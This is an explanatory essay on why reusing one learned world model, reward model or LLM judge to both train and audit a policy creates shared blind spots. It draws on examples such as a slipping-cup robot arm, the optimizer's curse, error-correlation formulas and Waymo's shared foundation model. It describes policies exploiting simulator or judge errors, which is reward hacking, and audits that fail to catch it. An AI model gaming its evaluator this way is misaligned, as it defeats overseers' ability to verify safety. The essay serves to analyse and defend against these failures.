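# Shared blind spots when the same learned model trains a policy and audits it

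## One learned model in two roles: trainer and auditor

Developers of AI systems often use one learned model to train another. The first model may simulate the world in which a robot practises, or it may grade the answers that a chatbot writes. Training then pushes the robot or chatbot towards behaviour that does well in the simulation or gets high grades. Afterwards, someone has to check that the result is safe. Reusing the model that did the training is often the cheapest way to do this, but a mistake in that model can misdirect the training and then cause the check to miss the damage.

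The *policy* is the rule being trained, usually a neural network, which picks actions or outputs. A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next from a situation and an action. A *reward model* scores behaviour so that training can push the policy towards higher scores. Either can serve as the *trainer*, and many projects combine the two. The *auditor* is whatever judges whether the policy is safe or correct, and an auditor that watches the policy in use is a *monitor*. *Ground truth* is the real outcome, established without the learned model in question. A *blind spot* is a set of cases that a model misjudges without flagging them as doubtful.

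### A robot arm and a slipping cup

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to move cups from a tray to a shelf. It records several thousand real lifts, nearly all of them successful, and trains a world model on the recordings. The model is accurate for almost every grip, but it has one blind spot. When the fingers pinch a cup lightly by the rim, the real cup slips out about half the time, but the simulated cup never does.

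The company then trains the policy in the simulator, where the arm can practise a million lifts without breaking anything. A reward model gives points for each simulated cup that reaches the shelf, with a bonus for speed. The rim pinch is the quickest grip and never fails in the simulator, so training increases its use from, say, 1% of lifts to 90%. The company certifies the arm by running 1,000 more lifts in the same simulator, with the cups in new positions, and nearly all of them succeed. On a real tray, the arm would drop about 45 of every 100 cups.

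This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy does well under a learned model because of the model's errors, and does worse in reality. By the end, the arm far more often does the thing the simulator gets wrong, though the simulator itself is no worse than it was at the start.

Roboticists have measured a blind spot close to the one in this invented example. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful cup lifts by a real robot arm, altered the movements, and ran them on the arm to confirm which ones now failed. They then fed the failing movements to a world model. After extra training on successful lifts alone, the model's predictions looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure in 27 of 30 cases (90%). Extra training that included verified failures cut this share to 33%. The sample is small and covers only one task. The researchers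 also chose the failing movements themselves, so the test doesn't show that a policy would drift into the blind spot during training.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency, which they call optimism bias, across 12 configurations of robot and video world models. They took actions that should succeed and spoiled them in six ways, including too weak a grip and a slip while carrying. Nine of the 12 configurations scored below 50 out of 100 for predicting the failure. The likely cause is the training data, because robotics teams record mostly successes and often filter out the failures. A simulator can get worse at predicting failures even as it improves on ordinary tasks. Further training on one robot's successful runs raised a model's task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure-prediction score from 48.7 to 23.1.

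### Ordinary errors and errors that training finds

Before training, the simulator in the example is wrong on one lift in 200, because the arm uses the rim pinch once in a hundred lifts and half of those slip. An engineer who repeats 600 random lifts on the real arm should see the error about three times. Random testing can find an ordinary error like this if it includes enough lifts. The engineer might also reasonably decide that a simulator that is right 99.5% of the time is good enough.

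After training, the same simulator is wrong about 45 lifts in 100, and the old figure of 99.5% does not apply to the new policy. Random tests inside the simulator will find none of these errors, however many the company runs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on learned simulators, similarly distinguishes a system that merely meets an unfamiliar state from an optimiser that searches over candidate actions and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. This search favours the actions that the model overrates, and the strength of the effect depends on how hard the optimiser searches.

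In the cup example, a dozen lifts on the real arm would expose the problem. Real trials help much less when the failure is rare or when a single failure would be a disaster.

In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a September 2026 survey of world models for robots and vehicles, Wang, Cheng and colleagues describe work in which the learned simulator becomes the whole environment. Policies act inside it, learn from its outcomes and are ranked by its results. According to the survey, this work established that one model can host both the policy's training and its audit. The survey adds that "a model that trains a policy cannot by itself certify it", because training has optimised the policy against the errors that the audit needs to catch.

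The survey presents this as reasoning and reports no experiment to test it. The qualifier "by itself" leaves room for the shared simulator as one source of evidence among several. For simulated evaluation in general, the survey's reference point is SIMPLER, a project that judges simulated tests by whether they agree with real-robot trials. Wang, Cheng and colleagues also call for an independent audit when the model and policy are repeatedly updated, to keep a shared error from passing back and forth between them.

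Wang, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position from safety engineering. They argue that a world model's value as an evaluator depends partly on its independence from the system it evaluates. They warn of *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a safety filter that reads the same corrupted camera feed as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake.

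### The same arrangement in language models

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training, much of which follows the same pattern. The policy, now the language model, writes several answers to a prompt. A second model, the judge, scores them, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Later, a judge grades the finished model. The counterpart of the rim pinch is an answer that is wrong or harmful in a way the judge misses.

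*From SFT to RL* (2026) describes training a small language model to find security flaws in software, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the default judge. The same judge filters the training examples, supplies the reward and grades the final results. If it accepts a plausible but mistaken account of a flaw, the mistake can enter the training data, earn reward and count as correct in the evaluation. Because the judge has the official description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, there is less room for error than in grading an essay. The researchers also compare several judges with human-verified results.

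Testing on new prompts does not remove the problem. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), scores rose on held-out prompts as well as training prompts. This is good evidence that the policy did not just memorise the training prompts, but the same judge scored both sets, much as the company tested its arm on new cup positions in the old simulator. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet measured the judge's agreement with humans or with other judges. It also presents the held-out score as a basis for choosing which version of the model to keep. A *held-out auditor* is a stricter requirement than held-out prompts, since nobody can ever have used its verdicts to train, tune or select the policy.

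When the same model trains and audits a policy, a second judge does not always find a distortion in the results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the training reward and also graded how harmful the trained models' answers were. The researchers re-graded a sample of 300 requests with a model from another developer, DeepSeek. The two judges' agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the comparisons between models came out the same.

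That result is only partly reassuring, because two judges also agree when both accept something false or unsafe, which is called *false agreement*. How often this happens depends partly on their *error correlation*, the extent to which they err on the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Agreement figures alone aren't enough to measure this correlation, because measuring it requires knowing which verdicts were wrong.

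### Degrees of sharing

The trainer and auditor have the most in common when they are the same trained network, with the same weights. In the studies above, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each served as both trainer and auditor in this way.

A looser arrangement adapts copies of one base model to several roles, as Waymo does for the driver, simulator and critic of its driverless cars. Each copy starts with the base model's errors, though later training may change the copies in different ways. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether post-training that makes a language model's writing more predictable also makes a judge from the same family prefer predictable writing. In the two model families tested, both with public checkpoints, the writing became more predictable but the judges' preferences barely changed. This is weak evidence about safety because it concerns literary taste,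 but it does show that a change in one role need not carry over to the other.

Trainer and auditor can also be separate models from the same developer or with largely the same training data. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B as one of the judges that supplied the training reward, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. The larger model's verdicts were held out from training, but both models come from the same developer and model series.

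The fullest separation between trainer and auditor uses different models, data and developers. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses a judge from a family unrelated to the models under test, to reduce the risk that the judge favours its own family's style. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. The paper treats a widening gap between their scores as a sign that the policy has learned to cater to the training judge, but notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

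Complete separation is hard to confirm. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Leakage* that most language model developers do not disclose their training data, and models now learn from a good deal of text written by other models. Separate judges can also share a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that where the rubric left important kinds of failure unspecified, even strong judges that followed it preferred the trained model. Judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training, a disagreement that changing the judge but keeping the rubric would not have revealed.

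Li and colleagues also measured how much the degree of relatedness matters. In their main comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of a small "student" model on each set. Judges then compared the two students' answers. The score below is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its related student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. It is averaged over both judges and two benchmarks.

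| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Bias towards the related student |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The ordering supports the idea that distance helps, but the figures do not apply directly to trainers and auditors. In these tests the related model wrote the training text. When it only picked the better of two answers, which is closer to what a reward model does, the bias in the same-model case fell to 5.2%. The score also compares two judges with each other, so a bias that both share cancels out. The score for GPT-4o paired with Meta's Llama 3.3 was near zero, which could mean that neither judge is biased or that both have the same bias.

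### Why developers share a model anyway

The most obvious reason to use one learned model for both training and auditing is cost. Yang and colleagues describe real-world robot data as slow and expensive to collect, with rare failures and safety-critical encounters especially hard to capture. A policy can also go through far more situations in a learned simulator than anyone could safely stage. Once a team has built the simulator for training, using it again for evaluation takes little extra work. Language-model judges are appealing substitutes for human graders for the same reasons.

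Developers may also lack a better judge. Li and colleagues found that researchers commonly use the most advanced model available both to write training data and to evaluate the result, because they want the highest quality in both. Using an unrelated model as the auditor can mean using a weaker one. The judge in *Towards Spec Learning* picked the correct answer in 70% of 20 mathematics pairs, 60% of 20 truthfulness pairs and 65% of 40 pairs from a question-and-answer site. The paper describes all three results as clearly above chance, but random guessing would get 12 or more of the 20 truthfulness pairs right about one time in four. An auditor like that has some independence from the trainer, but its own errors will cause it to miss a great deal.

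Some favor using one strong system for training, simulation and evaluation, as in Genie Envisioner, Wang, Cheng and colleagues' video-generating platform for robots. Others favor a separate checker that the policy's training has not shaped. For example, Check-VLA tests a robot's planned actions against a separately trained world model whose parameters stay frozen during the check.

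## How training selects for errors that the auditor shares

Small random errors in a learned model's scores can mislead a developer who uses them to choose between policies, even if the model has no blind spot as bad as the rim pinch. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyzed this problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option can rank first either because it is good or because its value was overestimated.

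### Picking the best of 100 policies

Suppose a company trains 100 equally good policies and scores them with a learned model whose errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores differ only because of these errors, so the policy with the highest score, which the company picks, is the one with the largest positive error. Smith and Winkler give the average of this error as 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. For 100 options it is about 2.5, half the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives as 5.015. The company therefore overestimates the policy it picks by about 2.5 points on average.

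The proof that the winner's score is too high on average doesn't depend on the bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives it in a few lines. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's average overestimate can't be below zero. It is above zero whenever luck sometimes decides the winner.

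Now suppose the company wants a second opinion on its winner. If it asks the same model again, it gets the same score, which is still 2.5 points too high. An independent auditor also makes errors, but on this policy they average zero, because the company chose the policy using a different model's scores. Most real auditors fall somewhere between. If the two models' errors have a correlation of *r*, the auditor's error on the winner averages *r* times the trainer's, so the audit overstates the policy's score by about 2.5*r*. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates this standard result about paired normal variables for use in search algorithms. At *r* = 0.5, the auditor's score is still 1.25 points too high. The company sees a gap of 1.25 between the two scores and may wrongly conclude that this is the trainer's full error.

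Whether a repeat test helps depends on where the error came from. Part of it may be chance, if the company scored each policy on a limited number of simulated lifts. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse the error that arises when developers compare several models on one shared set of test cases. If the errors are normally distributed and the models are equally good, the overstatement of the winner's score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve it. More cases don't reduce an error in the learned model itself, such as the rim pinch that never slips.

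The example of 100 equal policies is a worst case. When some policies really are better, the choice between them depends more on quality and less on luck. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values lay one standard deviation apart. According to their 2007 correction, the overstatement fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Their original paper had reported a fall to 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

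*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the case where scores vary because of both true differences between policies and errors in scoring. The fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real equals the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. If the true values of the 100 policies had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors, the winner would lead the average by about 3.5 points, and half of that lead would be error.

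The same paper covers the case where a developer tests one change at a time and keeps it only if it seems to help. If a change makes the system worse by one point and the test has a standard deviation of one point, the change will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, the test overstates the change's effect by 1.53 points on average, so a loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point. A company that keeps retraining a policy until it passes the simulator's test selects in much the same way, even though it never compares 100 policies side by side.

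An error that affects every policy equally doesn't affect the choice between them. If a simulator adds five points to every score, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler make a similar point about estimates that share a component, such as the amount of oil in a field that several drilling plans would tap. But safety audits often test whether a policy meets a fixed threshold, such as fewer than one dropped cup in 1,000, and a uniform error can change that result.

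Smith and Winkler's remedy is to blend each estimate with a prior expectation, giving the estimate less weight the noisier it is. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is a serious problem for a learned trainer, because a developer who doesn't know about a blind spot will underestimate the noise where it matters most.

### Choosing with one estimate and checking with another

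The standard fix in machine learning is to use one estimate to choose the best option and a separate one to estimate its value. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) presents the classic version, which corrects a fault in a popular training method called Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward just received to the highest estimated value among the actions available next. Using the highest estimate brings some of the optimizer's curse into each update, and later updates build on it.

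Van Hasselt showed the effect with roulette. The player can place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or walk away, which neither wins nor loses money. Walking away is the right choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning estimated that every bet was worth more than $22. With a learning schedule that earlier work had found better, the estimates were still above $9.50. All the bets had nearly the same inflated value.

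Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates them from separate sets of experience. When it updates table A, it uses A to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from B, and it does the reverse when it updates B. If A's estimate for an action is too high by chance, B's is no more likely to be too high as a result. In the roulette game, the estimates approached the true values much faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

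Van Hasselt notes that the method can underestimate the value of the best action, because table A sometimes picks a worse action and B's estimate is for that one. This is not a problem for an audit, because the auditor has to say how good the chosen policy is, and B's estimate of that is right on average.

The repair depends on both tables learning from the real roulette wheel. If they learned from a simulated wheel that paid out too often, they would both overvalue the bets, however carefully the programmer separated their samples. A developer who trains a policy in a world model and then audits it with fresh runs of the same model has the same problem. The fresh runs correct for chance in the training samples, but not for errors in the model itself.

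Double DQN, the usual adaptation of Double Q-learning to neural networks, picks an action with the current network and values it with an older copy of the same network, so the two are only partly separate. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this only partly removes the overestimation, and the paper goes back to training two separate value functions to reduce it further.

### When both judges accept the same mistake

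Many audits end in a verdict of safe or unsafe, with no score. For these, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for false agreement. They study two language models that judge the same false claims, but the arithmetic is the same for any two judges of unsafe cases. Let *p*₁ be the share of unsafe cases that the trainer accepts, *p*₂ the share that the auditor accepts, and *r* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

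FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from the judges making the same kinds of mistake. If each judge wrongly accepts 10% of unsafe cases, the formula reduces to 1% plus *r* times 9%. Out of 1,000 unsafe cases, the trainer accepts 100, and the table shows how the auditor judges those 100.

| Error correlation | Accepted by both, out of 1,000 unsafe cases | Share of the trainer's mistakes that the auditor misses |
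|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 across pairs of language models from different families. At that correlation, the auditor misses more than three times as many of the trainer's mistakes as an independent auditor would.

Training makes shared blind spots a bigger problem than the auditor's overall error rate suggests. Suppose the policy might do 1,000 unsafe things, and training removes the 900 that the trainer catches, leaving the 100 it accepts. A separate auditor that misses 10% of the original 1,000 would miss 33% of those 100 if its errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the trainer's. If the same model is both trainer and auditor, it misses all 100. The two auditors would score the same on a benchmark of ordinary unsafe cases, because each misses 10% of the original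 1,000.

Lowering the correlation between the auditor's errors and the trainer's may not help if the auditor's own error rate is high. An auditor with fully independent errors that accepts 30% of unsafe cases will miss 30% of the trainer's mistakes, which is barely better than the 33% above. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that a more diverse auditor may have a lower correlation but a higher error rate, so the total error can rise or fall.

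Two judges can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes. If the trainer accepts 10% of unsafe cases and the auditor accepts 5%, they both accept 0.5% of unsafe cases if their errors are independent, and 5% if the trainer makes every mistake the auditor makes. Even with that complete overlap, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.69. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report correlations as a fraction of the maximum possible.

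The formula describes a fixed set of cases. Gorbett and colleagues caution that two models' errors may correlate more when one model judges the other's output than when both judge the same prepared claims.

### Why some misranked pair almost always exists

The optimizer's curse concerns scores that are wrong at random, but a world model's errors have structure. More recent theory addresses whether a policy can always take advantage of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their true ranking. The simulator in the cup example fits this definition because it ranks the policy that relies on the rim pinch above the one that rarely uses it.

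Whether such a pair exists depends on which policies the developer might consider. The main theorem covers any set that contains some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment to it. On such a set, a world model is unexploitable only if it ranks all the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value, and in the second case it is useless.

A policy can be pictured as a panel of dials, each of which sets how often the policy takes a certain action in a certain situation. At any setting, there is a direction of turning the dials that improves the simulated result fastest, and a direction that improves the real result fastest. If these two directions differ, some small turn improves the simulated result while making the real one worse, so the simulator wrongly ranks the setting after the turn above the one before it. The simulator avoids such errors only if its direction matches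 the real one at every setting, and the paper proves that a simulator whose direction matches throughout even one small region must rank all the policies correctly.

The theorem still holds when restricted to the set of all policies whose results are within some small distance of the best possible, or to the set of all policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation. It also applies to reward models, for which Skalse and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2022.

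A separate auditor is also imperfect. If it is a learned world model, the theorem applies to it too, so there is some pair of policies that it ranks wrongly. Its advantage is that training has not selected for that pair. The theorem guarantees only that a misranked pair exists, not that training will find one, and the two policies may be so similar that the error is unimportant. The paper lists this as a limitation and describes small, rare misrankings as unlikely to matter for safety.

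Comparing only a handful of finished policies may not avoid the problem. For reward models, Skalse and colleagues showed that with a finite set of policies there is nearly always an imperfect reward function that is still safe to use, meaning that it never reverses the true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such general guarantee for world models. Its counterexample is mild, though, because it consists of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same, correct order. No imperfect but safe model exists in that case only because no model can get the order wrong. A developer with five candidate policies therefore still needs to find out whether their particular simulator ranks those five correctly.

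*Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) proves that a learned simulator ranks two algorithms correctly if the true gap between them is more than twice the largest error the simulator can make about either. If each policy's score can be off by at most five points, the better policy still scores higher when the true gap is more than ten. But the largest possible error grows quickly with the length of the task. By the paper's formula, an error of 1% per step brings it to 63% of its maximum after 100 steps.

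### How small errors add up over a long task

The *simulation lemma* is the basic result on how errors in a simulator's individual steps add up. It bounds the difference between a policy's total reward in the simulator and its total reward in the real world. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest possible version.

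Suppose the policy earns between 0 and 1 point per step, and the simulator gets the points right but sometimes predicts the wrong next state. Let *δ* be the largest share of probability that it ever puts in the wrong place, in any situation and for any action. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, by a discount factor *γ* per step. The effective horizon *h* = 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is also the highest possible total. The original lemma limits the error in the total to *γδh*². Lobel and Parr's version is

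error ≤ *h* − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *δ*))

With *δ* at 1%, the two limits compare as follows.

| Effective horizon, and highest possible total | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original limit is nearly ten times the highest possible total, so it rules nothing out. The standard proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, as if a simulation that had already gone wrong could go wrong by the same amount again, and over 1,000 steps this adds up to far more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the simulated future still overlaps with the real one.

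The limit can't be improved, because some pairs of worlds reach it. For example, suppose a robot earns one point per step until it drops a tray. The simulated robot never drops the tray, while the real robot has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the simulated total is 100 points and the real total is about 50, even though the simulator is 99% accurate when checked one step at a time.

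For a policy trained in the simulator, the possible loss is twice as large, because the simulator may overestimate how well that policy performs and also underestimate the policy that performs best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the trained policy falls short of the best one by no more than the sum of these two errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the sharper lemma to offer a limited guarantee. It sets aside small misrankings and asks only about pairs of policies where the simulator prefers one by more than some tolerance *ε* while reality prefers the other by more than *ε*. No such pair exists if the effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*:

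*H* = ½ · [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

If the simulator's largest error is 1% and the developer can tolerate misrankings of up to one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends it to 101 steps. The paper also gives a rougher rule that is easier to remember, which is that the horizon should stay below √(*ε*/*δ*). This yields 10 and 100 steps in these cases.

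Within the safe horizon, even the simulator that trained a policy can't confidently rank it above one that is much better in reality. This is the theory's strongest argument for sharing a model, and it doesn't require an independent auditor. But *δ* must cover the worst case, including every blind spot. The simulator in the cup example was wrong on one lift in 200 before training, and a developer who used that average as *δ* would calculate a safe horizon of about 15 steps. For the rim pinch, the simulator is wrong on half of lifts, and a *δ* of 0.5 gives a safe horizon of 2.4 steps.

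### Training moves the policy away from the data

Developers usually know a simulator's average error on recorded data, but that average holds only for situations like those in the recordings. *Distribution shift* occurs when a model has to handle cases that differ from its training data. It can happen by accident, as when someone moves a robot to a new kitchen, but here training the policy causes it.

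*RENEW* (2026) explains the mechanism for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. The world model is reliable only where the recordings are plentiful. A policy that plans in the model will find and use the unreliable parts, and nothing corrects the error because nobody collects new data. *Rollback* (2026) describes how policies that keep improving also drift towards the states that the simulator's data covers least.

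The optimizer's curse suggests why the drift can be so strong. Suppose that 50 of the 100 equally good policies behave much like the recordings, and the errors in their simulator scores have a standard deviation of 1. The other 50 behave in unfamiliar ways, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The best score among the familiar policies will be about 2.2 points too high, and the best among the unfamiliar ones about 6.7 points too high. The overall winner will nearly always be unfamiliar, even though the unfamiliar policies are no better and the simulator has no general bias in their favour. Selection favours the behaviour that the model predicts least accurately, because the largest overestimates occur there.

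*stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested how well several world models could plan a task after researchers changed visual details of the scene, such as colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. For most models, success rates fell sharply even when the changes were small. Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail, because successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors. The researchers imposed these changes, though, and a policy in training may drift in other directions.

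The remedy in *Rollback* is to keep updating the world model on real experience from the latest versions of the policy, so that its data covers the new situations the policy reaches. This should help the audit as well as the training, but it requires regular trials on real equipment. The updates always lag somewhat, because they correct the model in situations the policy has recently encountered. Another common approach, according to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, is to keep simulated runs short so that errors have less time to build up, which fits the logic of the safe horizon. The survey adds that training methods that use the model's internal structure to decide how to adjust the policy can be very efficient but are more vulnerable to the model's errors.

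### The size of the errors in practice

None of these results tells a developer how large the errors are for a particular robot or chatbot. The developer has to supply the standard deviation, the error rates, the correlation or the worst-case *δ*, and can learn them only by comparing the model with ground truth. The optimizer's curse also assumes a single choice from a fixed list, whereas training adjusts a policy thousands of times. Experiments on reward over-optimisation are needed to find out how the gap grows during training.

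Even a known *δ* may be a poor guide to the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two small worked examples with an effective horizon of 10, so the highest possible total is 10 points. In one, the learned model has a *δ* of 0.81, and the worst misranking is 0.66 points. In the other, *δ* is lower, at 0.64, but the worst misranking is 4.35 points. The guarantee would have allowed a misranking of about 8.5 points or more in both. A third model, with a *δ* of 0.14, ranks every policy in the example correctly.

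Further training can lower both the world model's scores and the real ones, although theory predicts that exploitation will raise the world model's scores while the real ones fall. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) took ten policies for each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, and trained them further against a frozen world model, with the ordinary physics simulation standing in for reality. On average, the real scores fell further than the world model's, by 22.4 points against 4.6 on the running task and by 28.5 against 17.5 on the walking task. The world model ranked policies in the wrong order 30% of the time on the running task and 20% on the walking task. For one running policy, the real score dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while the world model's score rose from 371.6 to 372.9, so an auditor using that world model would have reported a slight improvement.

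## The case for sharing one model

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has made a detailed public argument for building the policy, the trainer and the auditor from one model. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that generates the traffic in which the Driver practises, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. All three are "fueled by the same underlying AI", which the company calls the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo writes that "the power is in unity" and presents the design as a route to safety that is "proven, not just promised".

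The Driver is the policy. In training, the Simulator serves as the world model and the Critic as the reward model. Both later help test whether a new version of the Driver is fit for the road.

### How Waymo turns one model into three

The foundation model processes a scene at two speeds. A sensor encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) fast enough for split-second decisions. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the language model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane is clear. The World Decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

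The components exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that the network learns to use but people can't easily read. They also produce an explicit description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. According to Waymo, this description lets software check the Driver's plans, makes large-scale simulation efficient and physically correct, and gives the Critic verifiable signals to grade by. A mistake in this description could also spread. If the model failed to recognise a row of cones as a closure, the car might drive through it, the simulation might leave out the closure, and the Critic might not flag the error.

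Waymo adapts the foundation model separately to driving, simulating and criticising, which produces three large "teacher" models. These are too big to run in a car, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. The Driver on the road and the Critic that grades it were therefore adapted and distilled separately, which may have removed some errors inherited from the foundation model or added new ones that the two don't share.

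The Simulator may be less closely related to the Driver than the December post suggests. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model for simulation built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Knowledge from outside the fleet could make the Simulator's errors overlap less with the Driver's. The announcement doesn't explain how the Genie-based simulator fits with the foundation model.

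It can be used to replay a real drive with a different action and check whether the Driver could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. An overoptimistic simulator would do the most harm here. It would predict that the bolder driving was safe for the same reason that the simulator in the cup example predicted that the rim pinch would work.

### Learning in simulation and on the road

Waymo describes an inner and an outer loop of learning. The Simulator and Critic run the inner loop, in which the Driver trains in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The Driver receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

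In the outer loop, the Critic searches the fleet's driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better ways of handling those situations, trains the Driver on them, and tests the changes in the Simulator, "with the Critic verifying the fixes". The company says it releases the new Driver only after its safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk".

The Critic picks out the problems, helps with the training and checks the repairs, so it is not a held-out auditor. If it has a blind spot, it may fail to flag bad driving and may also fail to detect that a fix hasn't worked.

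Waymo has checks besides the Critic. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a release process that combines several evaluation methods with expert human judgment. Riders and local communities also report problems, so the company can learn about bad driving that the Critic missed.

Inside the car, a separate validation layer also checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent and considers it essential. But it is itself an AI system, and the December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the foundation model's World Decoder, so the layer may rely on the foundation model for some of its information. If it does, it could still stop the car from cutting too close to a truck that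 the model has detected, but it might not stop the car from entering a closure that the model has failed to recognise.

In its August post, Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Its answer is to make the Critic robust and discerning, but it doesn't discuss whether a Critic built from the same foundation model might share the Driver's mistakes. Waymo is more cautious about simulation, saying there is no substitute for real driverless miles because they reveal situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". This comes close to describing a blind spot, even though Waymo has every reason to trust its simulator.

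### Why a shared auditor might be the better one

Judging a policy can require the same understanding as performing the task. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision. The Waymo Driver must interpret the gestures, and an auditor that can't interpret them can't determine whether the car obeyed. If the Driver is built on the developer's best model of traffic, an auditor built on any other model will understand less of the scene.

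A weaker auditor can miss more than a shared one, even if its errors are fully independent. The earlier example of 1,000 unsafe things assumed that training removes all 900 that the trainer recognises, which is the worst case for a shared auditor. But training may stop too early, or a reward for speed may outweigh a penalty for risk. A small model in the car may also fail to learn everything from its teacher. If half of the 900 remain, the policy still does 550 unsafe things. The shared auditor still misses 100, while a separate auditor that misses 30% of everything misses 165. With these error rates, the shared auditor misses fewer whenever more than about 230 of the 900 remain after training.

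This is a good reason to keep a shared auditor, but it hardly justifies doing without a separate one, since only 30 of the 550 would get past both. The remaining objections to adding the separate auditor are its cost and false alarms.

An improvement to a shared model can also benefit every system built on it. Waymo recalls that driverless-car developers used to build separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, which became "unmaintainable at scale". It now prefers fewer, larger models, which benefit more from additional data and computing power. If engineers train the foundation model to recognise an unfamiliar kind of barrier, the Driver, Simulator and Critic can all benefit. A team with a separate auditor would have to do that work twice, and until it had finished, the auditor might flag good driving as bad or miss bad driving.

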